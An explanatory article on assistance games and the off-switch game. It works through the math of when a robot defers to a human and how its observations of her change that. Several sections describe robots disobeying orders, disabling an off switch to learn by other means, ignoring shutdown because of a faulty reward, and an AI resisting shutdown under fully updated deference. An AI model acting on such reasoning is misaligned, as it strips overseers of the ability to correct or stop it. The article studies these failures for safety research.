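# How what a robot observes of a human affects whether it defers or acts in assistance games

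## What is an assistance game, and what does it mean for a robot to defer?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share one payoff. The payoff depends on what the person wants, which only she knows at the start, so the machine has to infer it from what it observes of her. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these games to study how a system can help someone who has not written down all her wishes in advance. They ask when the system should act on its own estimate of what she wants and when it should leave the decision to her. The literature usually calls the two players the human and the robot, though the robot may be a program with no body.

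Suppose a household robot finds a crate of old cables beside the front door. The robot's owner may have put it there for recycling, or because she needs the cables tomorrow. The robot could act unilaterally and carry the crate to the recycling point. It could ask, which means sending her a message, reading her reply and then deciding what to do itself. Asking may take at least a little of her attention. Or it could defer (also called waiting), which leaves the decision to her: the robot tells her that it is about to take the crate away, then stands still until she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

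Obeying is different from all of these. A robot obeys when it carries out the instructions it receives, and a robot that always obeys might still never defer. It could take the crate out at three in the morning, before its owner can object, without breaking any order, because she gave none. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Carey and Everitt that gives obedience its own formal definition, alongside three related properties of AI behaviour. The rules of the games that follow guarantee obedience, because a robot that has waited is off once its owner presses the switch. The open question is whether the robot gives her the chance to press it.

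### Definition and origin

Assistance games were first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning watches someone act and infers her reward function, the numerical score that her behaviour seems to maximise. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using this technique to align a robot with a person. The first is that if the person wanted coffee, a robot that adopted her inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise her reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is harder to fix. The technique assumes that she does her task efficiently, as if no robot were there, but someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the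 spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person and the robot players in a single game.

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. A parameter, θ, represents the human's preferences. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The starting state and θ are drawn from a prior probability distribution that both players know, and θ stays the same throughout. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. In this original version, the players have the same information except that only the human sees θ.

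θ can encode almost any goal. In a programming task, for example, it might be the set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) had already described an assistant that sees the world and the user's every action but not her goal. They treated the user's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. When she is a player in the game instead, she has a reason to teach the assistant her goal. The broader term "assistance game" also covers cases in which neither player sees the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) give a full definition of these games in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

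Part of the interest in assistance games comes from dissatisfaction with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that aiming for a highly rated single reply discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging. In an assistance game, doubt about θ lowers the robot's payoff, so the robot has a reason to reduce that doubt. Laidlaw and colleagues also showed that the framework can scale. Their house-building task, modelled on Minecraft, has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier experiments had fewer than twenty. With their assistant, a simulated human placed or broke about 158 blocks per house, compared with 200 when building alone, and the pair finished more of the house. But the players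 can only move, place blocks and break them. The game has no off switch, and the evidence on deference itself is still mostly theorems about much smaller games.

### The moves of the off-switch game

The best known of these small games is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which reduces the problem to one possible action and one decision about it. The human knows U, the action's value to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

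The robot moves first. It can take the action at once, bypassing her (disabling the off switch is one way to do this). It can tell her what it would like to do and wait. Or it can switch itself off, an outcome the model scores as 0. If the robot waits, the human chooses between letting the action go ahead and switching the robot off. Both players then receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it go ahead |
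|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her choice makes a difference only in the middle row. In the other two the robot has already settled the matter.

None of these options lets the robot ask the human for information and still make the decision itself. Waiting tells her the plan but also hands her the decision. The table also simplifies by treating an action as worth the same whether it happens at once or after a wait, so consulting the human does not reduce its value.

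### Payoffs, beliefs and the value of information

The robot compares its moves by their expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose removing the crate is worth +10 to the owner if it is for recycling and −10 if she needs the cables, while leaving it is worth 0. The robot starts 60% confident that the crate is for recycling. Removing the crate immediately then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, a little better than leaving it.

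Now the owner walks past and drops a dead phone charger into the crate. Suppose she would do this 80% of the time if the crate were for recycling and 30% of the time if it were not. The robot can use this evidence to revise its confidence by Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for recycling and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for keeping, so the robot's confidence that the crate is for recycling rises to 0.48/0.60, or 80%. If she had walked past without dropping anything in, it would have fallen to 30%.

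In the version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the robot updates its belief in this way after every human action. Because the prior is common knowledge, the human can also work out what the robot now believes and choose her actions accordingly. The 80% and 30% figures come from a model of how she behaves, so if that model is wrong, the updated belief will be wrong too.

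Seeing her walk past raises the robot's expected payoff from 2 to 3.6. If she drops in a charger, which happens 60% of the time, the robot is 80% confident that removing the crate is right, and removing it has an expected payoff of 6. If she doesn't, the robot's confidence is 30% and removing the crate has an expected payoff of −4, so the robot leaves it alone and gets 0. Before the robot knows what she will do, its expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The increase of 1.6 is the value of information, which is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before deciding. Learning the crate's purpose for certain would raise the expected payoff by 4, to 6, because the robot would remove the crate in the 60% of cases where that is right and leave it in the others.

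A classic theorem is that the value of information is never negative for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore what they learn. The value is zero when nothing they might learn would change their decision. The same reasoning underlies the central theorem of the off-switch game, that a robot loses nothing by waiting for a human who always chooses correctly.

With two players, though, the value of an observation depends on how each of them uses it. A policy is a rule that determines what a player does given what they have observed, and an optimal policy pair is one policy for the human and one for the robot that together give the highest expected payoff. A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning illustrates this. The figures here come from a slide talk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published by the Future of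 Life Institute (2019). The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at $0.49 and a staple at $0.51, but the robot does not know this.

Left to herself, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. A robot that takes this as a plain preference for staples will then make 90 more, bringing the total to $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but a robot that reads her choice as near-indifference will make 50 of each, bringing the total to $51.00. This higher total depends on both her choice and the robot's interpretation of it.

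According to Russell's slides, the behaviours found in solutions to assistance games include the robot asking questions, asking permission, deferring, and letting itself be switched off. The rules of the game don't require any of these behaviours.

An optimal pair assumes that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which real people and machines often cannot do. Many results therefore use a weaker concept, the best response, which is the robot's best policy given the human's policy, whether or not the human's policy is good. A robot that defers in an optimal pair may have no reason to defer to a particular human whose policy is poor.

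### What "quality of observation" can mean

Whether the robot should wait depends on what it can observe of the human, and an observation can be good in quite different ways.

One factor is how reliably the human's decision reflects her interests. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human pressing the switch with a bolt of lightning cutting the power. The robot stops in both cases, but only the human's press is evidence that its action was bad. As an example of an unreliable decision-maker, they describe a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Something may well be wrong with the car's driving, but the toddler could hardly tell what, and it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

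The robot may also have learned a lot about the human before it has to decide. Suppose that after months in the house it is 99% sure the crate is for recycling. Acting at once now has an expected payoff of 9.8, and certainty would raise this only to 9.9. The owner can judge her own cables as well as before, but her answer is now worth only 0.1 to the robot, compared with 4 when it was 60% sure.

The robot and the human may also see different facts about the world. A robot might know the owner's preferences perfectly and still go wrong because it has not heard that a neighbour is coming at noon to collect the cables. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility in a footnote that a robot lacking some key fact may choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. The human can lack facts too. The owner might make a decision from the next room without having seen the swollen battery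 that the robot saw at the bottom of the crate. In the game that Garber and colleagues study, each side has private observations like these. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a case in which the human sees the hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

In all of these cases, deferring helps only if the human's decision carries useful information that the robot lacks. Suppose the owner waves the robot on with a fixed probability p, whatever the crate is for. In the earlier example with 60% confidence, waiting is then worth p × 2, which can't exceed the 2 from acting at once. If the expected payoff of acting were negative, waiting would be worth p times that negative number, and the robot would do at least as well by switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this argument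 in general form. Waiting can be better only if the owner's decision depends on what the action is worth and could change what the robot would otherwise do.

The argument depends on which payoffs the game counts. U is the value of removing the crate, and none of the table's four outcomes includes the value of being consulted. An owner might mind a robot clearing her hallway without asking, even when it guesses right. A robot that took this preference into account would have a reason to wait even if it learned nothing by waiting.

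## When does uncertainty about the human make a robot leave its off switch alone?

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Researchers disagree about whether a machine would let them. Some hold that it has no reason to resist unless somebody programs in a wish to survive. Others, following Stephen Omohundro, argue that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to turn this dispute into a calculation of whether the robot, given what it believes about the human, expects a higher payoff from leaving the switch alone or from bypassing it.

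### A human who never errs

Suppose first that the human is rational, which here means that she lets the action go ahead when its value U is zero or more and switches the robot off when U is negative. If the robot waits, its payoff is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(U, 0). Its expected payoff from waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's belief about U. Without consulting her, the robot can either act, which has an expected payoff of E[U], or switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. The better of these is max(E[U], 0).

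Waiting is at least as good because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every value of U. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

How much the robot gains by waiting depends on what it would otherwise have done. Compared with acting, waiting changes the result only when U is negative, when it replaces a loss with 0. The average gain is E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm that the human prevents. Compared with the robot switching itself off, waiting changes the result only when U is positive, and the average gain is E[max(U, 0)]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, which is the smaller of these two gains. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both gains are above zero and waiting is strictly better than either alternative. For the crate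 at 60% confidence, the gain over acting is 4, the same as the value of certainty, and the gain over switching off is 6, so Δ is 4.

The theorem does not require the robot's belief to have any particular shape. It holds even if the robot is nearly certain, although the incentive to leave the off switch alone may then be tiny.

Uncertainty about U makes the robot leave its off switch alone only if it can learn about U from the human's decision. In ordinary decision problems, an agent that is unsure of its reward can use the average of the possible rewards and behave exactly the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this assumes the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward. With a rational human at the switch, the robot can learn more, because her decision reveals whether U is positive or negative.

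A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from its owner. If it knows that removing the crate is worth +10, a rational owner will let it proceed, and waiting yields the same 10 as acting. If it knows the value is −10, she will stop it, and waiting yields the same 0 as switching itself off. Waiting ties with the best alternative in both cases, but a small chance of human error can break the tie. If there is a 1% chance that she stops a removal worth 10, waiting is worth 9.9 and the robot should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that, for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational.

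This calculation uses the robot's belief, whether or not it is true, so a robot that is certain but mistaken will bypass a fallible owner just as readily as one that is certain and correct.

### A human who sometimes errs

Real people make mistakes, so the robot needs a description of how the human's decision depends on what is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U], and the incentive to wait is

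Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

For a rational human, π(U) jumps from 0 to 1 as U passes zero, and the formula reduces to the theorem above. Δ can be negative when the human makes errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a noisily rational human who follows the Boltzmann model, letting an action of utility U proceed with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The parameter β measures how error-prone she is, with 0 for a rational human and infinity for one who decides by tossing a coin. With β = 5, she lets through an action worth 10 about 88% of the time but one worth 1 only about 55% of the time, so most of her errors concern actions that matter little.

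They combine this human with a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard identity for normal variables states that E[U·f(U)] = μ·E[f(U)] + σ²·E[f′(U)], where f′ is the slope of f. Putting π in place of f and subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative gives

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

C is the event that the human corrects the robot, meaning that she overrides what it would have done by itself. The term |μ|·Pr(C) is what her corrections would cost if they were as unrelated to the action's value as a lightning strike. The other term is the benefit of her corrections depending on that value: the average slope π′ measures how much likelier she is to allow an action when it is worth slightly more, and the robot's variance σ² multiplies it. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to stop the better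 actions, the robot should never wait. (The published proof sketch attaches its two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but the formula is correct.)

If the robot's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the human's β is close to zero, the benefit term is 0.242 and the cost term is 0.159, so the incentive to defer is 0.083. This is positive, as the theorem requires, but small compared with the value of 1 that the robot expects from acting.

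Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ, the robot's incentive to wait, for a rational human. It grows as σ increases and shrinks as μ moves away from zero in either direction. Further plots add the human's errors. The robot waits when its belief is wide and β is low. When its belief is narrow and β is high, it acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative. At μ = 0, the robot has no reason to prefer acting to switching off, and it benefits from waiting even for a very noisy human.

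The plots mark the boundary between waiting and not waiting with a black line. The paper does not give a formula for the line, but it is β = σ²/(2|μ|), and the robot should wait when β is below this value. If μ is positive and the stakes have a fixed size u, the action is worth either u or −u. Under a normal belief, the odds that it is worth u, and so that acting is right, are exp(2μu/σ²). The odds that the human decides correctly are exp(u/β). Waiting beats acting exactly when the human's odds of being right are higher, which means u/β > 2μu/σ². Since u cancels, the same condition applies whether the stakes are large or small.

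### How many errors can the robot tolerate?

The trade-off is easier to compute if the owner makes a cruder kind of mistake. Suppose she always works out the right decision but presses the wrong button with probability e, whatever the stakes. This example is not from the off-switch paper.

Write G for E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and L for E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. Acting at once is worth G − L. If the robot waits, the owner lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eL. Waiting beats acting when

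(1 − e)G − eL > G − L.

Cancelling G and collecting the terms in e gives L > e(G + L). Since G + L is the average size of U regardless of sign, written E|U|, the condition is

e < E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|.

The right-hand side is the share of the total stakes that comes from cases where acting would be a mistake. For the crate, where the stakes are 10 either way, it equals the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% confident should wait if its owner errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% confident should wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

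Now let U be normal with mean 1. The average size of a normal variable is

E|U| = μ(1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)) + 2σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Because G − L = μ and G + L = E|U|, the expected harm L is half of E|U| − μ. With a standard deviation of 1, Φ(−1) is 0.159 and φ(1) is 0.242, so E|U| is 0.683 + 0.484 = 1.167 and L is 0.083. Dividing 0.083 by 1.167 gives 7.1%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, E|U| is 1.0085, L is 0.0042, and the limit is about 0.4%. If the mean is 0 instead, G and L are equal, the ratio is one half, and the robot should wait for anyone who errs less than 50% of the time.

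The table sets these limits beside those for the Boltzmann human, again for a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from waiting for a human who never errs | Waits if wrong-button rate is below | Waits if Boltzmann β is below | Overall error rate of a human with that β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 22.1% | 2 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.125 | 2.3% |

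Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the tolerable wrong-button rate by a factor of about 17. The robot would then wait only for an owner who presses the wrong button less than once in about 240 decisions.

The Boltzmann human can err more often because she errs mainly when little is at stake. At the boundary, she is exactly as reliable as the robot's own guess for every size of stakes. With a standard deviation of 1, that guess is wrong in the 15.9% of cases where U is negative, so she can be wrong equally often. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot should defer to someone, because it also matters which decisions that person gets wrong.

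A designer could make the robot more tolerant by widening its belief beyond what the evidence supports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated population of customers. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what she wants, and the designer can make the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it is. As the robot's belief widens, its incentive to wait keeps rising, but the average value it produces peaks when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, then falls.

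In the basic game, with one possible action and a rational human, extra doubt would do no harm because waiting already gives the best result. But a robot with several actions also has to choose which to propose, and if it discounts good evidence, it will propose the wrong ones. In the simulations, the loss grew steeper as the number of options increased. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

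### Beliefs and errors of other kinds

The argument requires neither a bell-curve belief about U nor Boltzmann errors by the human. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow the robot to have any belief about U and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. They reduce the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

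From these numbers, acting beats waiting when the expected benefit that she would wrongly block exceeds the expected harm that she would rightly prevent. Written out, the condition is

Pr(good) × Pr(she stops it, if good) × average benefit > Pr(bad) × Pr(she stops it, if bad) × average harm.

This inequality follows from the proof of the paper's main theorem. The printed theorem has a slip in its last term, and the printed comparison between acting and waiting can never hold because it requires a sum of zero or negative terms to be positive.

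The kind of error an owner tends to make can change whether the robot should wait for her. Suppose a robot is 80% confident the crate is for recycling, so that acting is worth 6. A lenient owner stops 5% of good removals and allows 30% of bad ones. Waiting for her is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 7, so the robot should wait. A nervous owner stops 30% of good removals and allows 5% of bad ones. Waiting for her is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, so the robot should act. The nervous owner is better at catching the robot's mistakes, but she blocks too many good removals for waiting to be worthwhile.

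The wrong-button example is the special case in which both error rates equal e. When both rates are zero, the formula reduces to the original result that waiting is never worse, whatever the robot believes.

Wängberg and colleagues' formula multiplies the average error rate by the average value, which is correct only if, among good actions or among bad ones, the owner's errors do not depend on how much is at stake. Their description of their five numbers as a complete characterisation for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality is therefore slightly too strong. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the owner stops half of those worth 1 and none of those worth 19. She errs on a quarter of good actions, and their average value is 10, so the formula gives a loss of 2.5. The true loss is 0.25, because the actions she stops are worth only 1 each. The Boltzmann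 human also errs more when the stakes are small, so the five numbers do not describe her properly. The general expression for Δ, with π(U) inside the average, is correct in both cases.

Wängberg and colleagues keep both players formally rational by representing an erring human as someone who, with some probability, maximises the negative of her own utility. This doesn't change the numbers, because with only two options, choosing the wrong one is the same as choosing the best one for the reversed utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) nevertheless call it counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Their stronger objection is that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences from anything she does.

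In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human first compares several pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and reports which she prefers in each pair. The robot uses these reports to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to her old one, or let her choose. Her judgements contain random noise, so she errs more often when two recipes are close. The conclusions match the original ones. With a rational human, letting her choose is never worse than the alternatives. With a human who errs, the robot lets her choose only if its remaining uncertainty is large enough compared with the noise in her judgements.

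They also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only the single best-fitting utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a range of plausible functions sometimes did, and three different ways of approximating that range led to similar decisions. The theorem implies that a single-estimate robot never defers, so that part of the simulation illustrates the result more than it tests it. The similar decisions across the three approximations are more informative because they suggest that a rough measure of uncertainty may be good enough. Still, the simulated preferences came from the same general kind of statistical model that the robots used to learn them, and real preferences may not fit such a model.

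### What the argument assumes

The theorem requires a human who knows everything relevant to the decision. "Rational" in this game means that her choice always matches the true sign of U, and someone who reasons flawlessly from incomplete facts can still get the sign wrong. Garber and colleagues study a game in which the human and the robot each have private observations. In that game, the best joint plan can have the robot sometimes act without consulting the human, even when she is rational.

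The proof also requires the human and the robot to have the same payoff. Suppose a manufacturer gives the robot a private bonus b for every job it completes, so that acting is worth U + b to the robot while the owner still decides according to U. The robot then prefers acting to waiting whenever b exceeds the average harm of the actions the owner would stop. In the crate example, b would have to be above 10. With a normal belief of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, b only has to be above about 0.53, because many of the actions she would stop are only slightly bad. A small difference in goals can therefore make the robot act without waiting when the harms she would prevent are small, even if she never makes a mistake.

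Consulting her must also not reduce utility. If waiting reduces utility by c, the robot should wait only when Δ is greater than c, and a robot that is 99% sure about the crate has a Δ of just 0.1. Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages reduces utility by any amount, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never waits, however rational she is.

Finally, the game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. A robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. Over many rounds, the robot's belief would narrow as it watched her. For a fixed mean, the largest β at which it still defers falls with the square of σ.

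## Does a robot that has watched the human for longer defer less?

In the Gaussian game, watching the human for longer narrows the robot's belief about U, so the robot usually gains less by waiting. Suppose the belief starts with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the robot then receives signals of U, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1. After n signals, the variance of the belief is 1/(1 + n), so three signals reduce the variance to 1/4 and halve the standard deviation. If the mean is still 1, the highest wrong-button rate at which the robot will defer falls from 7.1% to about 0.4%.

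The signals usually move the robot's mean as well. The table shows the gain from waiting for a human who never errs, first for a robot whose mean stayed at 1 and then averaged over all the signals the robot might have received.

| Signals received | Standard deviation | Gain if the mean is still 1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.008 |

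The average gain from waiting falls much more slowly because some sequences of signals leave the mean close to zero, where the robot still can't tell whether to act. After 15 signals, a robot with a mean of exactly 0 gains 0.1 by waiting, which is more than it would have gained at the start. Long observation therefore removes the incentive to defer much sooner when the right choice is clear than when it is close.

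Even so, a well-informed robot has no reason to bypass a human who never errs, unless waiting has a cost.

### Learning from repeated orders

The calculation above doesn't specify where the signals come from. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns from the human's orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot hears the order before choosing what to do, so it is asking rather than deferring. They measure the robot's obedience, defined as the probability that it does what she ordered.

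Each action has features, such as how much floor space it frees and how long it takes. The human's preferences θ are weights on these features, and an action's value is the weighted sum. The weights stay the same, but each step brings a new situation that does not depend on earlier actions. The human is noisily rational, so the probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β).

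A simpler version with crates shows why obedience can fall. Suppose a crate of old cables appears every morning and the owner always wants the same thing done with it. She gives the right order 80% of the time. As before, the robot starts 60% confident that she wants the cables recycled, and the stakes are 10 either way. On the first morning the robot does whatever she says, because an order to leave the crate would cut its confidence to 27%.

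But if she orders the robot to remove Monday's crate and leave Tuesday's, the two orders cancel out. The robot is again 60% confident that she wants crates removed, so it removes Tuesday's crate against her instructions, for an expected payoff of 2. If an order to leave a crate came after five orders to remove one, the robot would disobey with 99.7% confidence. After enough orders, it knows what she wants and obeys only on the 80% of mornings when her order is right. It then earns an average of 2 more per morning than a robot that always obeys.

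Milli and colleagues call this extra reward the autonomy advantage. A robot can have this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. The optimal robot chooses the action with the highest value under its average estimate of the weights. Its expected advantage is never negative, because it could always have obeyed instead. For any robot whose estimate converges on the true weights, the advantage approaches the maximum possible and obedience approaches the probability that the human's order is best.

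When a human errs more often, the robot can gain more in the long run, but it also takes longer to learn from her orders because they are weaker evidence. The paper's simulations show the same pattern.

But if the human is rational, the optimal robot always obeys, no matter how long it has watched her. Her latest order is the best action under every set of weights the robot has not ruled out, so it is also the best action under the average of those weights. Observation reduces obedience in this model only because it helps the robot recognise her mistakes.

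### How the method of inference matters

The optimal robot combines the human's orders with a prior belief about her weights, which can take a lot of computation. Milli and colleagues compare it with a robot that has no prior and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that would make her orders most probable.

A robot's prior can make it disobey even the first order. If the crate robot started 90% confident that the cables were for recycling, an order to leave the first crate would lower its confidence only to 69%, so it would still take the crate away. A maximum likelihood robot has no prior, and Milli and colleagues prove that it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. They cap the size of the weights in the proof, because otherwise a single order would push the estimate to infinity. It follows that if some robot that acts on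 an estimate of the weights would follow the first order, the maximum likelihood robot will too.

Such a robot will never follow certain orders. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action strictly better than both of the others, so a robot that considers only these two features will treat an order to choose the middle action as a mistake.

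A maximum-likelihood robot also chooses the same action if it misjudges how noisy the human is. If it believes that β is twice its true value, its estimated weights double, but the ranking of actions stays the same. The optimal robot's choice can change, because β determines how much her orders count against the prior. With the 90% prior, a crate robot that thinks she is right 80% of the time disobeys her first order to leave the crate, but if it thinks she is right 95% of the time, its confidence falls to 32% and it obeys.

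The protection covers only the amount of noise. It still assumes that her errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors don't really follow it.

### A model with something missing

The robot may also be wrong about what the human cares about. Suppose the owner wants crates that contain batteries left for a specialist, but the robot's model has no feature for a crate's contents. Her orders will seem erratic to the robot, and it will override some that were correct.

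Milli and colleagues simulated errors of this kind with ten possible actions and a maximum likelihood robot. When the robot's model lacked features that mattered, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. When the model had irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right model but still converged on the maximum advantage. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

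The difference is partly geometric. If ten actions have only one feature, the best action is the one with the most or the least of it, so orders to take any of the other eight look like mistakes under any weights. If the ten actions have ten features with random values, each action is best under some set of weights.

Milli and colleagues use this property to test whether the model is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been its only evidence. If the robot has the right features and orders that no weights could justify are rare, a maximum likelihood robot should almost always have followed the order. (The paper has "undominated" here where the argument needs "dominated".) If the share of orders it would have followed is noticeably below one, the robot keeps obeying permanently.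 Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when none were.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) robot that would pass this test and still do harm. The human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action, which the robot always carries out in the bad way. The robot predicts the human's choices perfectly throughout the initial period, then repeats the bad action indefinitely, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the good action.

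### Errors that no amount of watching can correct

In Carey's main examples, the error is in the reward function. The human's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has given the robot the formula 2 + 52θ instead. With this error, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it believes about θ.

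In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss in each of these cases is 50, which lowers the game's expected payoff by 2.5. Since no payoff is higher than 2, the expected payoff is negative whatever the human does.

Adding a shutdown order does not help. Suppose the human can tell the robot to shut down, for a payoff of 0, after it has started on the risky course. The faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores her. Learning more about θ would not change this, because the robot would continue for either value of θ. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the order, she can secure an expected payoff of 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the order works.

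Carey says that a mistaken prior causes the same problem. If the crate robot assigns zero probability to the owner needing her cables, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayesian updating only multiplies the prior. However many times she stops the robot, it will attribute her decision to error.

The deference theorems do not cover these cases, because they assume that the robot's beliefs come from a correct model. Carey chose the 10% fault rate and the loss of 50, so the examples don't indicate how common such failures would be. He argues that they are realistic because nobody can program a robot to reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers will have to use approximations, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown button is there for when other precautions have failed. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also argues that an AI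 may not learn people's actual preferences, and may not value learning in the first place.

### Learning with the switch disabled

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that even a robot with a correct model may have a reason to bypass its owner if it can learn what she wants another way.

Suppose the crate robot is 60% confident that the cables are for recycling, and the owner presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. The robot could instead look at her calendar, which is right about the crate's purpose 95% of the time. Acting on the calendar is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, so the robot prefers that to waiting.

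The robot can look at a calendar without disabling anything. But once it has looked, it is more than 92% sure of the answer whatever the calendar shows, so leaving the decision to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time would lower its expected payoff. If she might switch it off while it is looking, it also has a reason to disable the switch before it looks. With an owner who never errs, waiting would be worth 6, and no other source of information could improve on that.

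### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this possibility into a general objection to relying on uncertainty to make an AI defer. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the objection. Programmers might hope that an AI unsure of its goal will accept being shut down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't, but Yudkowsky argues that the AI would do better still to learn what they know and then pursue the goal itself.

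Suppose an AI thinks one of three goals is right and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it rules that goal out and considers the other two equally likely. Pursuing the right goal is worth 90 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, so picking one of the two has an expected payoff of 45. If the programmers can achieve 60 by themselves, shutting down is better than guessing. But if the AI can avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which goal is right and then pursue it, it can achieve 90. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

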